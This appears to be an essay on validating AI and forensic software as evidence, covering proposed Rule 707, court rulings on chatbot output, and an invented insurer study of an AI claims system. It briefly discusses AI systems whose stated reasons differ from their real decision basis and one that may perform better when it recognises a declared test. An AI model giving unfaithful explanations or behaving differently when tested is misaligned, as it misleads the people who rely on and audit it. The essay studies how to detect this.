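Durán and colleagues (2024) defend computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in relying on a program's output without fully understanding it, if testing and sound development show that the program is reliable. Suppose a DNA program has analyzed thousands of known mixtures like the one on the door handle, and has almost never given a high ratio to someone who did not contribute. A juror who can't follow the mathematics still has a good reason to believe the result. People trust a friend to recognize a face for similar reasons, even though the friend can't explain how.

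In *The opacity myth*, Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022), who develop forensic software, also put validation first, but they deny that their methods are beyond understanding. They were replying to an interview study that had asked judges, lawyers and others about algorithms described as often being black boxes "even to their developers". They call this a false premise, arguing that developers can describe the algorithm exactly and share the data and software. They consider the human examiner's judgment more opaque and harder to validate.

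They also reject the idea that jurors have to understand the method. In their view, jurors need to know whether anyone has validated the system under conditions like those of the case, and whether it worked well enough.

The comparison with examiners is fair, given how little McVeigh could tell the Maryland court about his own threshold. But a developer may understand exactly how a program learned from its training data and still be unable to say why it gave a sample a ratio of 10,000 instead of 100. The argument is most convincing for the systems that Morrison's group builds, which apply a statistical model to measurements. It is less convincing for a large language model, because researchers still need experiments to find out what drove a particular answer.

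Validation records also have weaknesses. Abebe and colleagues cite a list of eight validation studies of TrueAllele, another DNA program. The chief executive of its maker co-wrote seven, and the eighth acknowledges help from him and two employees. The results could still be right, but a court would have more reason to trust them if outsiders had run the tests. Even an independent tester has to choose test samples, which may not resemble the one from the door handle.

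### Letting the defense choose the tests

Abebe and colleagues propose that the defense choose both the kinds of sample and the measure of performance. They call this robust adversarial testing. If *A* is the program and *F* is the set of sample types that the defense has chosen, the program passes only if

check(*A*, *Q*) = pass for every sample type *Q* in *F*.

Suppose the mixture on the door handle comes from two people and contains between 100 and 200 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA. The defense could ask for the program's error rate on each of these types:

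- two-person mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA
- two-person mixtures analyzed on the same manufacturer's equipment
- two-person mixtures in which one person left two to four times as much DNA as the other

A program that does badly on any one of these three fails, even if its average across them looks good. For example, averages hid the heart disease model's frequent failures on poor-quality heart tracings.

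A practical difficulty with the proposal is that a narrower type leaves fewer samples to test. If only 20 known mixtures closely resemble the one on the handle and the program gets all of them right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still about 14%. Abebe's group would count a type with too few samples as a failure, so a lawyer could make almost any program fail by describing the sample in enough detail. The researchers recognize this trade-off and note that a judge can exclude test results that are irrelevant to the case.

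A sound program can also fail by chance. Suppose the defense picks 20 types, and the program has a 5% chance of failing each one. If the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The two sides would need to agree on the types and the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

Adversarial testing makes the dispute over interpretability less stark. An expert who can read the program will have a better idea of where it might fail and which samples to ask for, and the tests then show whether she was right. She can also test the program without reading it, but only if its owner lets her run it.

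### A readable rule and a written explanation

A language model's written explanation is not necessarily how the model decides, even if it looks like a readable rule. By contrast, suppose a simple program reports a person as a possible contributor to a DNA mixture whenever all of that person's markers appear in it. An expert can apply this rule to any sample by hand and will always get the program's answer, because the rule is how the program decides.

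Suppose a laboratory asks a language model about the same door handle. The model answers that the defendant is a possible contributor because all of his markers appear in the mixture. That reason may be true, but the model might give the same answer about someone whose markers are missing, just as the heart disease model gave cholesterol as its reason but relied on age. The written explanation therefore needs validation too.

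A readable rule can still be a bad one, but the expert can see its weaknesses and warn the court about them. For example, a mixture from five people contains so many markers that an innocent person's may all be among them by chance. The expert can also see which inputs depend on human judgment. If an analyst has to decide whether a faint signal is a real marker, two analysts may get different answers from the same rule, just as two fingerprint examiners may count different numbers of minutiae.

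NIST published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs, and its users should be able to understand that explanation. The explanation should also correctly reflect why the system produced the output or how it works, which NIST calls **explanation accuracy**. Finally, the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

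NIST separates explanation accuracy, which is close to what language model researchers call faithfulness, from decision accuracy. The explanation accuracy principle can conflict with the demand that users understand the explanation, because a short account of a complicated calculation has to leave things out. The principle sets a goal, but developers still have to find a way to test whether they have met it.

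### Proposed Rule 707

When an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 already requires the side calling the expert to show that the AI is reliable. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a technician with no knowledge of a face recognition program runs it and tells the jury the result. A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would extend this requirement to such cases.

Law360, a legal news service, printed an early version of the text. Under that version, a judge could admit "machine-generated evidence" without an expert only if the evidence met the reliability requirements of Rule 702. The version applied only where Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusion from a human witness. It exempted basic scientific instruments and did not mention explanations.

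The committee responsible for the draft received 59 written public comments by the February 2026 deadline, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by its chair, a federal judge (Furman, 2026). Three comments supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Supporters of the proposed rule included the American College of Trial Lawyers, whose *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI outputs often serve the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standards. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), argued that the rule would probably encourage people to offer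 unreliable evidence. Some critics feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would let parties avoid calling one.

People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department told the committee that it would rather have no Rule 707 and that judges can already ask for an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders are seeing such evidence now. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but she did not accept this for the output of an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents. One witness in the U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Owens and this witness could both be right, because unchallenged evidence seldom leads to a written ruling and Owens was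 not talking only about generative AI.

In May 2026, the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. The side offering the evidence would now ordinarily have to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee also considered requiring an expert in every case, but preferred this version.

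The draft note that accompanies the rule falls between Garrett and Rudin's position and Durán's. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been established. The side offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Judges would also consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators and the other side could access it, and whether its output could be reproduced. These conditions would make adversarial testing much easier.

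The note likens an unexplainable system to a witness who relies on experience, and who is supposed to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. Courts have often admitted testimony from firearms examiners who could say little more than that the agreement was sufficient, so a judge who applied the note strictly might require more of a program than of an examiner.

Neither the revised rule nor the note addresses a model's explanations of itself. The judge would consider whether the other side had received enough information about "how and why the process works". A party might give the other side the model's own account to meet this condition, and nothing in the draft specifically requires anyone to check that the account is accurate. The expert requirement offers some protection, but not if the expert just repeats what the model wrote.

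The rule is a long way from taking effect. The committee put off a second round of public comment so that technical experts and litigators could discuss the draft at an October 2026 symposium. In its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice urged the symposium to ask whether the opposing party can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Officials are now "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Judges therefore still have to rely on the existing rules at the end of 2026.

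### Language models' answers in court

Courts have said little so far about using a language model's answers as evidence. A New York court issued one early ruling, *Matter of Weber*, in October 2024. An expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check a damages calculation but could not recall what he had asked it or explain how it worked. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different figures. This small reproducibility test gave him information that no explanation from Copilot would have. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that a court should hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

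In January 2025, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's written testimony because it cited articles that did not exist. The expert had used GPT-4o to help draft it. The other side could expose the error by looking for the articles, without access to the model. A model's statement about why it reached a conclusion is much harder to check.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's argument that a gap remains when the witness is not an expert. He argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. If a neighbor had told the officer the same thing, that testimony would generally be inadmissible hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones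 a jury may hear.

Furman reports his committee's doubts about this approach. The remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. If a lawyer asked ChatGPT in front of the jury why it had named the defendant, it would only write another explanation that nobody had validated. The draft note to Rule 707 suggests a better challenge, which is to show that the system's outputs contradict each other. If the lawyer gave ChatGPT the same file 20 times and it named the defendant only 12 times, the jury would have a much better idea of how far to trust the officer's report.

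## A validation study for an AI system that states its criteria

Running one file through a model 20 times tests a single conclusion. A company that uses a model for thousands of decisions needs a planned study, which it can build from the tests of examiners and models described so far. The example in this section is an invented insurer whose AI system approves or refuses home insurance claims and gives customers its reasons. The numbers about the insurer and its system are also invented, but those credited to a named study are real.

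OSAC's *Human Factors in Validation and Performance Testing of Forensic Science* (2020) is the closest thing to official guidance. It gives advice on testing forensic examiners but sets no requirements, leaves out costs and mentions automated systems only in passing. Much of the advice still applies to the insurer.

### Fixing the system and the scoring rules

The insurer first records what it is testing: the model version, the instructions, the temperature and any records the system can look up. Before running any claims, it also writes down how it will score the answers and which results would count as a failure. OSAC suggests registering such a plan publicly, so that researchers can't change their hypotheses or analysis after seeing the data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly recorded its thresholds before one model's first answer. One prediction was that this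 model would differ detectably from language models in at most 9 of 27 comparisons. It differed in 13, and the paper lists the prediction as missed.

A firearms test from 2023 shows what can happen when participants misunderstand the rules. Collaborative Testing Services sent out bullets from a known gun and four questioned bullets, none of which came from that gun. Error rates on the company's firearms tests are usually 1% or less, but on this test 19% of the answers on the three difficult bullets were false identifications. AFTE (2024) investigated and interviewed some of the examiners responsible. One had planned to answer "inconclusive" until the laboratory changed its quality manual three days before the deadline. The examiner took the change to require a definite answer and reported three identifications.

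The supposedly identical test sets also differed, as the laboratory that bought two copies had found. AFTE's committee scanned the bullets in ten sets. In some sets, the three bullets from the second gun resembled one another far more than they resembled the known bullets, while in others the scans showed no such difference. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, the 2026 critique of proficiency tests by Scurich and Albright, argues against pooling the answers for this reason. But the differences don't fully excuse the false identifications, since an examiner with poorly marked bullets could have answered "inconclusive".

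The critique also objects to the scoring. The company counted "inconclusive" as correct, partly because experienced examiners had given that answer when they tried out the test. The insurer should decide in advance whether "correct" means what the policy requires or what most claims handlers would do.

The insurer can give every run the same claim file, but the runs may still differ if the system also looks up past claims. The insurer therefore has to freeze a copy of those records for the test.

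### Getting the rule in writing

Before the system sees any test claims, the insurer asks it what rule it follows. The system answers that it approves a claim if the policy covers the event, the customer reported the damage within 30 days, and receipts support at least 80% of the amount. Because it states the rule in advance, it can't adjust the rule to suit a particular answer. The rule is also precise enough for someone else to apply, unlike one that only required "adequate receipts".

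Asking for a rule can change the behavior the insurer wants to test. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had AI agents judge whether financial returns in a dataset were predictable. When the instructions included an explicit 5% decision rule, 100 conclusions switched from positive to not positive, and none switched the other way. The insurer should therefore ask for the rule in one session and run the claims in fresh sessions that don't contain it. If the insurer plans to put the rule in the system's everyday instructions, it should instead test the system with the rule included.

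### Choosing claims with known answers

The insurer writes 1,000 claims for the test, of which 600 should be payable. Past claims would be more realistic, but an earlier handler may have decided them wrongly. OSAC likewise prefers specimens made for the purpose, because the researcher knows the truth about them.

The correct decision on an insurance claim is less certain than the source of a fingerprint. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), which tested six language models on 3,780 synthetic insurance claims, four claims experts checked about a tenth of the claim families without seeing the answer key. They agreed with the key on 97% of payout decisions. With a key like that, a tester can't tell a system that is right 97% of the time from one that is always right. The insurer should have experts decide its claims independently and exclude any claim they disagree about from the accuracy score. It can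 still use those claims to test whether the system gives the same answer when it sees a claim again.

Of the 1,000 claims, 400 are clear and 600 are near one of the limits in the stated rule, such as claims reported after 28 or 33 days. The insurer should not choose the difficult claims by running each one a few times and keeping those with mixed answers. A system that approves a claim 90% of the time has a 34% chance of giving mixed answers in four runs. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 65 refund, warranty and claim requests this way. In 34 further decisions on each request, only 24 of the 65 still looked like close calls.

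Each claim gets its own session, so the system can't infer an expected number of approvals. The 2023 firearms test had this problem, because some examiners assumed that at least one bullet had to match.

### Accuracy and repeatability

The insurer runs every claim once, then mixes the same claims into later batches without marking them as repeats. This system must approve or refuse every claim. If it could also refer claims to a person, the insurer would have to report how often it did so. These are the invented results:

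| | Clear claims (400) | Near a limit (600) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, of payable claims | 3 of 240 (1%) | 27 of 360 (8%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Wrong approvals, of other claims | 2 of 160 (1%) | 48 of 240 (20%) | 50 of 400 (13%) |
| Answer changed on the rerun | 8 (2%) | 72 (12%) | 80 (8%) |
| Wrong when always guessing "approve" | 161 (40%) | 219 (37%) | 380 (38%) |
| Wrong when predicting from the stated rule | 12 (3%) | 108 (18%) | 120 (12%) |

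The system is right on 92% of the claims, but that figure doesn't show that it approves a fifth of the difficult claims it should refuse. The insurer should also break down the results by type of claim. In InsClaimBench, the model Kimi K2.6 made the right payout decision on 87% of auto claims but only 70% of medical ones.

### How much the stated rule explains

The last row of the table comes from independent predictors, who could be claims handlers from another company. They read the stated rule and each new claim, but not the system's answer or the reasons it gave for that claim, and predict whether it will approve. They are wrong on 12% of claims. Always guessing "approve", the system's commonest answer, is wrong on 38%. The rule therefore removes

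(38 − 12) / 38 ≈ 68%

of the error.

No fixed rule could remove all of it, because two runs disagree on 8% of claims. If every claim is equally unstable, the repeat formula implies that about 4% of the decisions are unpredictable. Only 34 of the 38 points were ever removable, and the rule removed 26 of them:

(38 − 12) / (38 − 4) = 26 / 34 ≈ 77%.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues call this ratio completeness in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). They devised it to measure how much of people's predictable behavior an economic theory captures. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) uses a version of it.

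Instability is seldom spread so evenly across claims. If the system answered 16% of the claims at random, with even odds, and the rest the same way every time, the best possible prediction would be wrong on 8% of claims instead of 4%. The rule would then explain 26 / 30, or about 87%, of the variation that any rule could explain. The true figure lies between 77% and 87%. To narrow the range, the insurer can run every claim 20 times and check whether the unusual answers are concentrated in the same claims.

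The figure also depends on which claims the insurer chose. Fudenberg and colleagues give the same warning about their own measure. The rule removes 93% of the error on clear claims but only 51% on claims near a limit. If the insurer had chosen 900 clear claims and 100 near a limit, the overall figure would have been 89% instead of 68%, with the same system and rule.

A tougher comparison, like the one used to measure simulatability gain, uses a second group of predictors who know the insurance policy but have not read the system's rule. Suppose they are wrong on 20% of claims. Reading the rule then removes only 8 of those 20 percentage points of error, or 40%. The other 18 points of improvement over always guessing "approve" came from knowing how insurance works. The insurer should publish both figures.

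### Altering stated and unstated features

The next step is to investigate the claims that customers reported a few days late, which account for 70 of the 108 wrong predictions near a limit. The system approved these claims, although its stated rule was to refuse them.

To test whether the AI system uses the deadline at all, the insurer takes 200 approved claims that meet all three conditions. It changes one thing at a time in each claim and runs each version in a new session.

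| Change to the claim | Refused afterwards, of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Different street name | 21 |
| Reported after 40 days instead of 10 | 26 |
| Receipts for 50% of the amount instead of 90% | 178 |
| Three earlier claims by the customer instead of none | 74 |

The first two rows show how many answers change anyway. If the system followed its rule, it would refuse all 200 claims after the third or fourth change. The receipts clearly matter, but the deadline makes so little difference that chance could explain it. The customer's earlier claims matter a good deal, although the rule doesn't mention them.

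The insurer has to guess which unstated features to try, and recent studies suggest two that it might overlook:

- **Past decisions.** Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a refund request from a guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. With three similar past cases marked "deny", the model refused the request six times out of six. With the same cases marked "approve", it approved all six times, and the reason that the researchers print cites only the written policy. Across all 65 requests, changing the marks raised the approval rate by 39 percentage points. In a separate run, an instruction not to rely on past decisions cut the effect only from 39 points to 29.
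- **The names of the options.** Some models choose among options that the user defines in writing. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found that in three of four such models, an option's name could override its written definition. The insurer could rename "approve" and "refuse" as "A" and "B" to see whether any answers change.

### Test claims in live work

The system may behave differently in a declared test, so the insurer writes another 600 claims and randomly selects half to submit as a declared test. It submits the other half through the ordinary website under false customer names, much as the Houston laboratory disguises its blind tests, and the accounts department blocks the payments. The system gets 24 of the 300 declared claims wrong and 42 of the 300 disguised ones, a gap that would be unusual by chance.

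Because the claims were randomly assigned, harder claims are an unlikely explanation. The system may have recognized the declared test, or the live system may be looking up newer decisions that are missing from the frozen copy. The insurer can distinguish between these possibilities by rerunning the disguised claims with the frozen records. Until it knows, it should use the live error rate of 14% when deciding how far to rely on the system.

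### Reading mixed results

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, separate two things that a court needs to know about an examiner. Method conformance is whether the examiner followed the procedure that defines the method. Method performance is how well the method distinguishes mated from nonmated pairs. A method's test results apply to a case only if the examiner followed the method. The insurer could likewise find that clerks who apply the stated rule are nearly always right, but this would not show that the system is reliable unless the system followed the rule too.

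**An accurate system can state a false rule.** Suppose the system is right on 98% of claims and gives poor receipts as its reason for refusals, but actually relies on customers' earlier claims, which happen to correlate with poor receipts. The insurer can use the decisions for claims like those in the test, but it should not send out the reasons, because a customer who reads that the receipts fell short will look for more of them and may be refused again. Accuracy may also fall sharply if the insurer starts selling to people with no claims history.

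**The system follows its stated rule, but the rule is wrong.** Suppose instead that the system refuses every late claim, as stated, but the policy excuses customers who were in hospital. These errors are easier to deal with because the insurer can use the stated rule to predict which claims are affected, find the customers and correct the rule.

**A true rule and misread facts.** The system may apply the 80% limit as stated but add up the receipts wrongly. The predictors used the correct total, so this error looks at first like a false rule. To tell the two apart, the insurer can ask the system for its total or put the correct total in the file.

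The InsClaimBench results show that an insurer can't infer from correct payout decisions that a model judged the rules correctly. Depending on the model, 48% to 67% of claims had the right payout decision but at least one wrong rule judgment, while 2% to 5% had every rule right but the wrong decision. The first figure is high partly because each claim involved about 23 rules. Even a model that judged 95% of the rules correctly got every rule right on only 37% of claims. The models also judged the rules and decided the payout in separate requests, so the rule judgments were not their reasons for the decision.

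The researchers also altered facts in the claims. Even when a model got the original amount right and judged every changed rule correctly, it got the new amount wrong in 9% to 19% of cases.

### What forensic scientists already do

Some of these steps are established in forensic science, and others are proposals that nobody has tried on examiners.

| Step | Status in forensic science |
|---|---|
| Cases with known answers | Standard in black-box studies |
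| Unannounced repeats | Done in a few large studies |
| Results by difficulty | Recommended, and done in some studies |
| Plan registered in advance | Recommended |
| Blind tests in live work | Done in a few laboratories |
| Recorded features compared with conclusions | Done for fingerprints |
| Numerical rule stated in advance, then used by others to predict new cases | Proposal |
| Stated and unstated features altered one at a time | Hardly possible with examiners, but common in AI research |

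OSAC comes closest to the missing step by advising researchers to describe a method fully and check that participants follow it. It warns that a black-box study may otherwise measure error rates without making clear what method it tested. But checking that an examiner completed each step of a procedure is easier than checking what "sufficient agreement" meant to them. No published study of an AI system seems to combine all eight steps either.

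### What the study costs

The experts' and predictors' time costs far more than running the model. If three experts spend 15 minutes on each of the 1,000 claims, they need 750 hours, or about 94 working days. If one person from each of the two groups of predictors spends five minutes on each claim, they need another 21 days. Running all the claims 20 times, plus the altered and disguised versions, takes about 22,000 runs, which cost $2,200 at ten cents each.

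The insurer could save most of the experts' time by having them check a random tenth of the claims, as in InsClaimBench, where the check still cost the equivalent of 35 days of the experts' regular pay. Language models could replace some of the human predictors, but then the results would no longer show that a person can use the rule.

A small insurer that can't afford the whole study should keep the known answers, the reruns and the altered claims. It could put off the live test but would then have to treat its error rates as provisional. If it skips the altered claims, it should stop presenting the system's reasons as the basis for its decisions.

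### Retesting after an update

A laboratory director quoted by OSAC asks whether a method is valid, whether examiners apply it properly, and whether they still do so over time. For an AI system, the third question comes up whenever the supplier changes the model or the insurer changes the instructions, the settings or the stored records. Results for a related model are a poor substitute for a new test. When Yao and colleagues changed the marks on past cases, approvals by Claude Haiku 5.5 rose by 28 points, while the researchers detected no such rise for the larger Claude Opus 5.5.

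A retest is much cheaper than the first study because the insurer already has the claims and the experts' answers. Suppose a new version gets 78 of the 1,000 claims wrong, compared with 80 for the old one. The two versions disagree on 170 claims, about twice as many as two runs of the old version did. Different customers are now getting wrong answers. The new version states the same three-part rule word for word, but predictions of its answers based on that rule are wrong on 21% of claims, up from 12%. Checking only the number of wrong answers would not reveal that the stated rule now describes the system less accurately.

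The insurer should keep a few hundred claims in reserve and test each update on some of them. If it tests only on the old claims, its staff may end up adjusting the instructions until the system passes those particular claims. The insurer also has to keep the reserved claims off any service whose supplier might train on them.

The insurer can catch unannounced changes to the system by rerunning 100 of its saved claims each month and comparing the answers with the originals. About eight answers should change by chance. If 20 change, the insurer should treat the system as a new version and test it again.
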